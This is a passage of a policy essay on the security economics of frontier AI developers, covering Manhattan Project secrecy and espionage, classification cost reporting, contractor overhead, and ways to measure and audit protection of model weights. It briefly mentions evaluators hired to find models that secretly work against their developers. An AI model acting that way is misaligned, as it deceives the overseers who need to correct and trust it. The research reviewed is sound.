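In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, told President Roosevelt that building an atomic bomb would cost about $400 million. He advised Roosevelt to ask Congress for most of the money as funds the president could spend at his discretion, because defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) calls Bush the father of the nuclear black budget, meaning money whose purpose the government hides even from most of the legislators who approve it.

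Fear of German spies was only part of the reason. Bush also doubted that any committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, worried that Congress might cut off its funding or investigate its leaders after the war, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

Some legislators tried to find out what they were paying for. Senator Harry Truman spent years trying to audit the project. Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise it on the floor of the House unless officials told him what it was for, but later relented. Officials eventually told a small group of politicians about the project and relied on them to approve further requests and keep their colleagues quiet. Bush's worry about leaks had some basis, since Truman disclosed the project's aim to a constituent.

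The Manhattan Project ended up costing about $2 billion, five times Bush's guess. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) argues that secrecy masked the overrun. Secrecy probably caused little of it, because nobody had built such plants before and openly funded weapons programmes also overrun badly. But it kept out people who might have asked whether the extra money was well spent.

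### What the project's security cost

No separate figure seems to exist for what the Manhattan Project spent on security or counterintelligence. About 80 percent of the project's money went to the plants in Tennessee and Washington state that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, received 4 percent, or about $80 million.

The way the army organised security helps explain the gap in the accounts. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the project's security division took 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from a War Department pool and recruited many civilians. It had eleven branch offices across the country. Even at a hypothetical $10,000 a year each, the 162 soldiers would have cost $1.6 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the project's total cost. That figure excludes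 the civilians, the plant guards, the military police, the scientists' bodyguards and the FBI's work.

Other security costs were part of the price of ordinary goods. The army told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers had to split orders for raw materials among several firms, and the army divided up blueprints so that no one person could see what a plant was for. These rules presumably raised prices and caused delays, and the extra cost would have appeared in the accounts as spending on equipment, materials or construction.

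The time lost to secrecy may have mattered more than all of this. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Without compartmentalization, he said, "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". Szilard was a fierce critic of the policy, and his estimate can't be tested. He also said that important matters leaked between compartments, which is hard to reconcile with such a long delay.

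Witnesses less hostile to the policy had similar concerns. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in 1942 exempting more senior people from the restrictions. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, worried about poor contact with the other laboratories. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the policy so depressing. The restrictions did cause friction, but the eighteen-month figure comes from one critic.

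Groves put speed ahead of security when the two conflicted. In July 1943 he ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer, despite a counterintelligence officer's warning that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. Groves wrote that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

A government with secret funds and no commercial competitors made much the same trade-off that AI developers make now, because it believed it was racing Germany. This weakens the view that competition between companies is the main reason for poor security, since any organisation that fears coming second has a reason to accept security risks.

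### Leaks and spies

The Manhattan Project's agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which information reached unauthorised people, as well as about 100 of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

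An organisation that follows up every rumour will record more leaks than one that ignores them, so a high count does not prove that security was poor. How much rivals learned matters more, and the project's staff misjudged this badly. Its internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had stopped spies from obtaining substantial information (Aftergood, 2014).

Spies in the Manhattan Project, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. They made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's workforce. The Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from two separate sources, which reassured them that it was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first nuclear test in August 1949. American agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war.

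Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway estimates that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen information, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view, arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, though Holloway's estimate is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation.

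Even if the stolen designs saved the Soviet Union only a short time, they may have had large consequences. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1948 because he feared the United States would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. If the stolen designs affected his decision, much of the harm from the project's security failures fell on people in Korea, who had no say in its budget.

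The project did keep its secrets from Germany and Japan, but neither country tested its defences much. Wellerstein attributes their ignorance largely to their weak intelligence operations inside the United States, and notes that they missed many prominent leaks.

Much of the secrecy also served to keep Congress and the public from discovering the project, and most scientists from understanding all of it. It did little to stop Fuchs, who was already working on the project.

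In August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published a long technical account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report. Groves supported publication because a single official text would set the limits of what former staff could discuss. Gordin thinks Groves's critics had the better argument, since the Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve.

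### The nuclear budget after the war

Later secret programmes inherited methods from the Manhattan Project, including compartmentalisation, hidden budgets, cover stories and minimal notice to Congress. But secrecy gradually became less of an obstacle to calculating the total cost of nuclear weapons.

By 2011, most American spending on nuclear weapons was public, yet the official cost estimate was about $200 billion while another was $700 billion over ten years. Wellerstein found that classification explained very little of this difference. People disagreed mainly about how far future projects would exceed their budgets. Stephen Schwartz, who edited a history of the weapons' costs, also blamed officials' unwillingness to track down expenses scattered across dozens of organisations.

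Opening the accounts was not enough to produce a reliable total for security spending. An AI developer that opened its accounts would have the same problem if it had never tracked that spending separately.

### Adding up the cost of classification

In 1994, at the urging of Representative David Skaggs, the US government first reported how much it spends on protecting classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, collects cost estimates from agencies. A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw requires the office to report them to the president every year.

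The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* put government security spending at $18.39 billion and private companies' at $1.49 billion. The table shows only the government figure.

| Category | Estimate for 2017 | Change from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting classified computer systems | $6.59 billion | +4 percent |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion | +28 percent |
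| Physical security | $2.63 billion | +8 percent |
| Vetting staff | $2.14 billion | −10 percent |
| Training | $0.84 billion | +14 percent |
| Everything else | $0.75 billion | About +4 percent |

These totals depend heavily on what agencies count. The instructions in the CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2017), a standard form agencies had to fill in, excluded counterintelligence and the general protection of staff and property. Under those rules, much of the work of the Manhattan Project's security division would not have counted.

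Agencies also counted a resource only if it spent at least 51 percent of its time protecting classified information. Suppose an agency employs 100 guards at $100,000 each. If each guard spends 40 percent of the time on classified areas, the agency reports nothing for $4 million of work. If each spends 60 percent, and the agency counts the guards in full, it reports $10 million for $6 million of work.

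The agencies counted also changed over the years. The 2009 total left out six intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, because their costs were secret, according to the National Coalition for History. ClearanceJobs reported that the 2016 estimate of $16.89 billion included $2.38 billion for the intelligence agencies. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that government spending had almost doubled since 2009, but part of the increase may have come from counting more agencies.

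The industry figures had a different weakness. The National Archives' *2007 Report to the President* based its estimate of $1.26 billion for that year on a sample of 593 companies that volunteered. Companies with orderly accounts may be more willing to volunteer, and their costs may not be typical. Ten years earlier, the industry estimate had fallen by 73 percent in a single year while the government estimate rose by 28 percent.

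In 2017 the oversight office warned that nobody could audit or reconstruct the figures agencies submitted to it, and asked for security to have its own line in agency budgets. Its *2018 Report to the President* left out the annual statistics while the office looked for more accurate ways to collect them. Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) listed classification costs among the missing data.

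The office then asked agencies only what they spent on investigating people for security clearances. They reported $1.5 billion for 2021, $714 million for 2022 and just under $300 million for 2023. In its *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024), the office said agencies had probably counted differently each year and called the estimating process "useless". A year later, ClearanceJobs still described the figures as volatile.

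An AI developer's published security budget could be just as unreliable. One company might count "security-adjacent" jobs, as Anthropic did in its staffing forecast, and another might not, so the two could report very different sums for the same protection.

High security spending may also reflect how much an organisation chooses to keep secret. In 2017, American officials classified new material about 49 million times because it drew on existing secrets. The government spent only $103 million on declassification, and the oversight office warned that neglecting it makes storage and protection more expensive later. An AI developer could likewise save money and let staff talk more freely by no longer protecting outdated methods.

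### How contractors pass on the cost

Defence contractors also have to protect classified information, but their customer usually pays for it. American contracting rules let a contractor recover reasonable spending on guarding its plant and meeting military security requirements. If a guard or a safe serves only one contract, the company can charge the cost to that contract. It pools shared costs, such as the wages of a team that monitors the whole company's network, as overhead and divides them among its contracts.

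Suppose a contractor spends $500 million a year on labour for its contracts and $20 million on shared security. It adds 4 cents to each dollar of labour, so the cost of a contract with $100 million of labour includes $4 million for security. If the contract reimburses costs, the government pays that $4 million. If the price is fixed, the contractor includes the expected cost in its bid and pays any excess itself.

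Companies that bid for the same classified work must meet similar security rules, so a careless company can't easily undercut a careful one. This removes much of the competitive pressure that AI developers face. But a contractor that can pass on its costs has less reason to look for cheaper protection. The customer may also see only an overhead rate, with no separate amount for security. Most of the $1.49 billion that industry spent in 2017 was probably government money, even though it did not appear in the government's own total.

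### The F-35 and its suppliers

Paying the main contractor's security costs doesn't protect a project if its suppliers have weak security, as the theft of F-35 designs through less secure companies showed. Jeffrey Ladish said in a talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that China had used much of the stolen material to build a copycat aircraft, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of a fighter's design was stolen.

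Suppliers can have very weak security. In 2017, Australian officials disclosed that an intruder had taken about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from an aerospace subcontractor with about 50 employees. The company had left default passwords in place. The data was commercially sensitive but not classified.

Paying for security through overhead works poorly for a small company. A monitoring team that costs $1 million a year adds 0.2 percent to the labour costs of a contractor with a $500 million wage bill, but 20 percent to those of a subcontractor with a $5 million wage bill. The subcontractor may go without the team, lose the contract to a cheaper bidder, or need the main contractor to provide the protection. AI developers have the same problem with small suppliers, such as the data-labelling companies whose contractors gained access to Mythos Preview.

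Security measures can also create new targets. Ladish recounts that Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The CIA kept its staff records elsewhere, so American diplomats missing from the stolen files might be CIA officers, and the agency had to withdraw many of its people. An AI developer that vets its staff more thoroughly will also hold files that a blackmailer would want.

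### Google after 2010

Google, which had no state customer to pay for its security, announced in January 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. Over the following years it rebuilt how employees reach internal systems. The new design, BeyondCorp, checks the user and the device at each request instead of trusting a computer just because it is on the office network.

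Google does not appear to have published the cost, most of which was probably engineers' time. The case shows that a private company can make deep changes to its security after a theft, at least if it detects the theft and has a very profitable business to pay for the work. But the redesign mainly addressed outsiders who had got into the network, and it did not stop Linwei Ding, who already had legitimate access.

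### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The clearest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AI developer is that the government kept paying when the cost of the bomb rose fivefold, while a developer that raises its prices may lose customers to a competitor. The developer could recover some of its security costs through government contracts, as defence companies do. But if the government accounted for 2 percent of its sales, the developer would recover only about 2 percent of its shared security costs from those contracts, unless the government agreed to pay more.

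AI companies employ many foreign citizens and cannot grant security clearances, but the Manhattan Project also relied on foreigners and on people who would have failed a strict security check. Fuchs was a German refugee who came with the British team. The project accepted such risks because it was short of trained scientists, as AI developers are today.

The spies' motives may differ more. Most nuclear spies acted from political conviction. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that money will matter more in AI, since penalties are lower in the private sector, and that nationalism or a belief in open-source software could also motivate spies. It also warns against excluding people on weak evidence. The United States deported the Chinese-born engineer Qian Xuesen over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

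The assets themselves are harder to compare. A government can keep a bomb locked in a guarded store, while a commercial model has to be available to customers all day. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, also accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, and the Soviets still had to build plants to produce plutonium after stealing the design. Nuclear history is therefore a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets than to the theft of weights, because weights are a finished product.

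Britain and the United States tried to slow other countries' nuclear weapons programmes by buying up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to produce, but it was good enough for making plutonium, and their spies had supplied a design for a plutonium bomb. The stolen design thus weakened the controls on ore. Stolen algorithmic secrets could weaken American restrictions on AI chips in a similar way, since a method that halves the computing needed for training helps a Chinese developer as much as doubling its supply of chips.

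However, theft usually saves a rival much less time in AI. Spying may have saved the Soviet Union two or three years in building a nuclear weapon, which it could not have bought. Stealing a model that is already on sale saves a few months, which would rarely justify security on the scale of a nuclear programme.

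## Measuring security so that outsiders can check it

Customers, investors and regulators could not tell from a published security budget how much protection an AI developer's money buys. Until they can find out, a developer that invests more than its rivals gets little credit for it.

### Why a weak test helps so little

In Anderson's used-car example, taken from the economist George Akerlof, the market ends up with only bad cars because buyers cannot recognise the good ones. Only a strict inspector would help. If the inspector passes all 100 good cars, worth $3,000 each, and half of the 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each, a car that passes is worth $2,333 on average, and owners of good cars still won't sell at that price. If only one bad car in ten passed, the average would rise to $2,818, which some of those owners might accept. A security certificate that careless developers can easily obtain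 therefore does little for careful ones.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects to the comparison because sellers may know as little about their security as buyers do. It cites a Forrester survey, carried out for Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its own controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. Frontier developers may have the same problem. Anthropic, for example, needed an outside tip to learn that contractors were using Mythos Preview. If so, a good measure would help the developers themselves, even if nobody else saw the result.

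Security measurements that outsiders can check would also help developers trust one another. ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety policies, points out that a company cannot demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Large investors are better placed to check than most outsiders, because they can ask to see a company's confidential test results before putting billions of dollars into it.

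### Five possible measures

A useful measure should predict theft, be hard to game, allow outsiders to check it and reveal little to attackers. No common measure does well on all four.

| Measure | A real use | Does it predict theft? | Can a company game it? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it help thieves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or staff | Anthropic's forecast that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security | Weakly | Easily, by relabelling jobs | Only with access to the accounts | Hardly |
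| List of controls | The Pentagon's security scores for contractors | Partly | Easily, if it scores itself | Yes, by inspection | A total hardly does, but a list of gaps does |
| General certificate | Business customers' checks on suppliers | Weakly, for weights | By choosing which systems to include | Yes, through the auditor's report | Hardly |
| Red-team results | The Bank of England's programme of simulated attacks on banks | Fairly well, for attackers like the testers | By setting easy terms | Yes, if the testers are independent | The outcome hardly does, but the method does |
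| Estimated cost of a theft | Brokers' prices for ways to break into phones | Better for criminals than for states | Not easily, if outsiders set the price | Yes, if the price is public | Slightly, by pointing to the cheapest target |

Spending and staff numbers are most useful for following one company over time, provided it doesn't change what it counts.

Lists of controls give more detail, but the result depends on who fills them in. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes NIST SP 800-171, a US standard that the Pentagon requires many of its contractors to meet. Contractors score themselves from −203 to 110. According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021, and an outside consultant put it at −142 the following year. The company corrected its score only after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle.

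Even an accurate count of security controls can mislead. A developer with 261 of the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 framework seems almost fully protected, but the missing control could be the one that finds stray copies of the weights.

The best-known general certificates are SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion of a company's controls, and the more demanding version covers how they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation identifies and manages security risks. Under both, the company has a lot of say over which systems the auditor examines. OpenAI and Anthropic offer both to business customers, yet the assessments reported in December 2026 put the two companies no higher than SL3. The certificates are useful to a law firm that wants its documents kept private, but they can't show whether a developer could stop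 a spy agency. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* sensibly treats SOC 2 reports as one of several items for an auditor to review.

Under Brundage's standard, stealing a model should cost much more than recreating it. The ideal figure for applying this standard would be an estimate of the cost of theft. Market prices for software flaws indicate part of that cost. In 2019 Zerodium, a company that bought unknown software flaws to resell to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner, and up to $2 million for the same thing on an iPhone. These prices depend on how many governments want to break into each kind of phone as well as on how hard it is to do, so the higher price for Android doesn't by itself show that Android phones had become harder to break into.

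RAND warns against applying such prices to states. In its example, a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that uses the flaw against 50 targets pays an average of $10,000 per target, and almost nothing extra for the fifty-first. A developer could get its own figure by offering a reward to anyone who stole a dummy file the size of its weights. If nobody claimed a $5 million reward, criminals of ordinary skill would probably struggle to steal the real file. But a foreign intelligence agency would not reveal its methods for the money, so an unclaimed reward would not show whether a state could steal the weights.

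### What ten failed attacks prove

Red-team results come closest to measuring the thing itself, since the testers actually try to reach the weights. But a series of failures proves less than it seems to. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

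p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten failures in a row, the upper bound on the chance of success is about 26 percent, because if the true chance were any higher, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

The table applies the formula to longer series, assuming that each attempt costs $1 million, the most that RAND's third class of attacker would spend on one operation. The last column is for the case where the true chance equals the upper bound and ten real attackers, all as good as the testers, each try once.

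| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success | Cost of testing | Chance that at least one of ten real attackers succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | $10 million | 95 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent | $30 million | 63 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent | $59 million | 40 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent | $299 million | 10 percent |

The true chance may be far below the bound, and a developer will usually have other evidence that it is. But testing alone is an expensive way to show that a theft is very unlikely.

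The calculation also requires independent attempts. If one team tries ten variations on the same idea, it may fail ten times for the same reason, such as not knowing about a flaw in the network cards. In the extreme case, the ten attempts amount to one, and the upper bound is 95 percent.

Time limits weaken the evidence further. Suppose each of the 30 failed attempts lasted four weeks. An equally skilled attacker who kept trying for a year would have 13 such periods. If the chance of success in each period were independent and equal to the 10 percent bound, the attacker would succeed about 73 percent of the time. Real attackers may run out of ideas, which would lower that figure, or learn from their failures, which would raise it. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range took more than 15 hours, so a test that stopped after ten hours would have counted them as failures.

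However many times weak testers fail to break in, their failures don't show that a stronger attacker would be unlikely to succeed. RAND estimated in 2024 that a crime syndicate was far more likely than a lone professional to exploit a flaw in a company's machine-learning software. A state might also bribe an employee, which commercial testers usually aren't allowed to do.

Anderson explains why even heavy testing can leave a system open to attack. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, only 1 percent of the total, and so has almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which doesn't follow from his assumptions, but his conclusion holds either way.)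 He suggests making the critical part of a system small enough to find all its bugs. RAND wants short, simple code around the weights for the same reason.

A developer can learn more by hiring two teams that work independently. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The real total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws.

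Outsiders need to know the terms of a security test as well as its outcome. At SL3, RAND calls for an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as an insider. If a developer announces only that its red team failed to break in, outsiders can't tell whether the testers had just a week and no starting access. The developer should also state the team's budget, time limit and starting access, and how long the defenders took to notice each attempt.

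### Rating a developer on RAND's scale

RAND's security levels describe which attackers would probably fail, so a list of installed controls is not enough to justify a rating. An assessor would also need to find every copy of the weights, check that the controls work in practice, and see the results of test attacks by people comparable to the attackers that the level is meant to stop.

Two competent assessors could still disagree about whether a company meets SL3, because RAND defines an SL3 system as one that "can likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders, without attaching a percentage to "likely". If both assessors think the company would stop a syndicate 85 percent of the time, one who takes "likely" to mean 80 percent would award SL3, while one who takes it to mean 90 percent would refuse. They could also disagree about whether to include copies in cloud partners' data centres, or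 whether a company qualifies if it would stop a syndicate but not a disloyal administrator.

Disagreement is likely to be greatest at the highest security levels. RAND's experts differed relatively little about ordinary digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical entry, suppliers and human intelligence, which matter most against states. Ratings also lose precision as people repeat them. Reuters described the December assessments as "at or just below" SL3, whereas the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) described them as "at or below" it, which could include SL1.

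An experienced commercial team can probably test whether a developer meets SL3. Testing for SL4 requires knowledge of what foreign agencies can do, much of which is classified, so government testers seem the natural choice. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who judged both companies to be short of SL3, wants the government to share its classified threat assessments and its expertise with developers, according to the Free Press Journal.

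Intelligence agencies that test a developer's security have a conflict of interest, however. In Anderson's example, an American agency discovers a flaw in Windows. It can protect Americans by telling Microsoft, or it can keep quiet, use the flaw to spy on hundreds of millions of foreigners, and take credit for the results. An agency that found a flaw in a developer's own code would have good reason to report it, but it might hesitate if the flaw were in software that foreign governments also use. The developer would therefore need an agreement in advance about what the testers must disclose.

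Nobody could afford a realistic test of security at SL5, because the attackers at that level may spend up to $1 billion on one operation. An SL5 rating would therefore have to rely mostly on reasoning about the system's design.

The levels become less reliable as measures when developers use them as targets, as Google does in its framework and Anthropic does in its recommendations for the industry. A developer that must reach a level by a certain date can narrow what the level covers instead of improving its security. Anthropic, for example, excluded insiders from the threats that ASL-3 covers. ailabwatch presumes that Anthropic did this because it couldn't meet the old standard, and argues that the exclusion leaves the company exposed to outsiders too, since many attackers can hack an employee and use that person's access. RAND also anticipated that a fixed checklist could divert a security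 team from its company's particular weaknesses. Unannounced tests would help, because developers couldn't prepare just for them.

Ratings should also expire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers* calls for assessments at least once a year and after any significant change. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task AI can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold between annual assessments.

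### Who examines the developers now

No leading developer appears to have published an independent audit of how well it protects its weights. Existing public grades measure something broader than weight security. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded the companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic led five of the six categories, including information sharing, where it got a B+.

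Experts can agree about what a company publishes without knowing whether a thief could get in. Developers score higher on the index for being open, which is reasonable to encourage, but one with excellent defences and few publications would score badly. These grades are therefore unsuitable for comparing the risk of weight theft.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits with access to confidential material and includes model theft in their scope. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far one can trust an audit's conclusions. At AAL-1, the lowest level and, according to the paper, the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more confidential evidence and covers the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible,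 but at AAL-4 auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

These levels measure confidence in the audit, whereas RAND's measure the strength of the defences. If an AAL-1 audit found that a developer had reached SL4, a reader would have good reason to doubt it, so a rating should state both levels.

The outside reviews that developers are now arranging mostly concern how models behave. In November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring, Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. This work matters, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face, but none of the listed tasks is to test whether someone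 could steal the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the trade body for frontier developers, distinguishes between checking whether a company's own assessment supports its conclusions and testing those conclusions by independent methods. Checking is cheaper and reveals mistakes in reasoning, but only independent testing is likely to reveal an attack that the company's security team never considered.

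A company can also examine itself through an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a department can have deeper and more continuous access than most outsiders. The department could tell directors if the security team's reports were too optimistic, but outsiders would still have to trust the board.

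### Who pays the examiner

Anderson reports that when vendors began to pay for security evaluations, they could look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating secure computers, the government had carried out the evaluations and relied on the results itself. A later European scheme had the vendor pay a commercial laboratory, and the international Common Criteria adopted the same arrangement. Laboratories needed a licence, which they could in theory lose, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he worked on. A few disputed cases can't show how often evaluations went wrong.

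Even honest testing laboratories can produce a misleading result if the developer can choose among them. Suppose each laboratory would independently pass an insecure developer by mistake 20 percent of the time. An insecure developer that secretly tried five laboratories and published only the best result would have a 67 percent chance of getting a pass.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, would standardise audit contracts to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable audit, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. A public register that listed every audit before it began would expose the failed ones.

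AI evaluators already face similar pressures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Many are small non-profits. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says "the problem, as always, is money". If all developers paid into a shared fund in proportion to their revenue, the link between a company's payment and its own result would be weaker.

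### Publishing results without helping thieves

A thief could use a full audit report to find weaknesses, so developers can't publish everything. One solution is to give the report only to a regulator. In the Bank of England's CBEST programme, specialist testers imitate real attackers against financial firms' live systems. Regulators see each firm's results and publish the common weaknesses without naming firms. This gives officials with legal powers good evidence, but customers and investors still can't tell which firms are more secure. The regulator also ends up with a collection of reports that spies would want, and governments have failed to protect sensitive records before, as when millions of American security-clearance files were stolen.

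Publishing a grade while keeping the evidence private would give the market more information. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry scheme in which outside assessors audit developers, a committee reviews the findings, and a public registry lists the developers that pass. The scheme could suspend or withdraw a certificate.

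Publishing a low grade would point thieves towards the weakest developer. But capable thieves already probe their targets, and they would learn far less from a grade such as "SL2, assessed in March" than from a list of faults. The grade would also give the developer's customers and investors a reason to demand improvements. The assessor could reduce the risk by delaying publication for, say, 90 days so that the developer can make urgent repairs.

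The third approach is to place evaluators inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an American policy proposal from late 2026, would have dedicated examiners work inside developers, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has also called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. An examiner who is there every day can see whether staff follow a rule when they are busy, which a yearly audit may miss.

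Embedded evaluators are also new insiders, which adds to the risk of theft. ITPro reports that OpenAI's assessors may receive source code and model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Developers can avoid most of the added risk by having evaluators use the same restricted interfaces as employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only on site, to a few members of the audit team.

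Staff also need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. If employees fear for their jobs, evaluators will hear less about weaknesses. Agreeing on a written list of permitted subjects before the evaluators arrive would protect both the secrets and the people who speak up.

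### What insurers and rating companies know

An insurer has a better incentive to judge risk accurately than an auditor whom the developer pays, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Anderson mentions laboratories that the insurance industry runs to test equipment for its members. The price of insurance could also be a measure of security. If an insurer charged $60 million a year for $1 billion of cover against weight theft and expected to pay out 60 percent of its premiums in claims, the price would imply a 3.6 percent annual chance of theft.

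Outsiders can learn much less than that from present insurance prices. Ordinary cyber policies mainly cover lawsuits, interrupted business and the cost of responding to a break-in, and they commonly exclude the lost value of stolen intellectual property. Insurers also have almost no past thefts of frontier weights to base a price on. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), a study of American policies by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, found that some insurers charged a flat rate and others started from the customer's revenue or assets. Only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for security practices. A premium may therefore reflect a company's size more than its defences.

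Insurance terms can still change which security measures companies adopt. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. This probably led some companies to add a second login step sooner. It is harder to show that insurance reduced break-ins overall, because attackers and defences were also changing.

Security-rating companies scan an organisation's systems from the internet, and there is evidence that signs visible from outside have some value in predicting security incidents. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues used 258 such signs, including badly configured servers and spam coming from a company's network, to predict more than 1,000 reported incidents. Their method identified 90 percent of the organisations that suffered an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others.

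Those rates are less useful than they sound when incidents are rare. If 10 companies in every 1,000 suffer a breach in a year, the method would flag 9 of them along with 99 companies that suffer none, so only about 8 percent of its warnings would be right. That might be enough for an insurer with thousands of customers to adjust its prices, but it is weak evidence about any one company. There are also few frontier developers, and the servers that hold their weights should not be visible from the internet. A bribed researcher could copy a developer's files even if its public systems were in perfect order.

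Better insurance data would require policies that cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude these risks, and to require explicit cover from the frontier developers they buy from. For weight theft, an insurer's inspection before it issues a policy might be more useful than the price it sets, because an insurer with $1 billion at stake could demand a serious red-team test and refuse to cover a developer that would not allow one.

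## Mandates, liability and public money

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer with weak security, but no law seems to require developers to insure against weight theft. Governments have stronger tools, each suited to a different reason developers spend too little on security. They can set a minimum level of protection, hold careless developers liable for harm done with a stolen model, require developers to report thefts, or pay part of the cost of security themselves.

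### Matching the remedy to the cause

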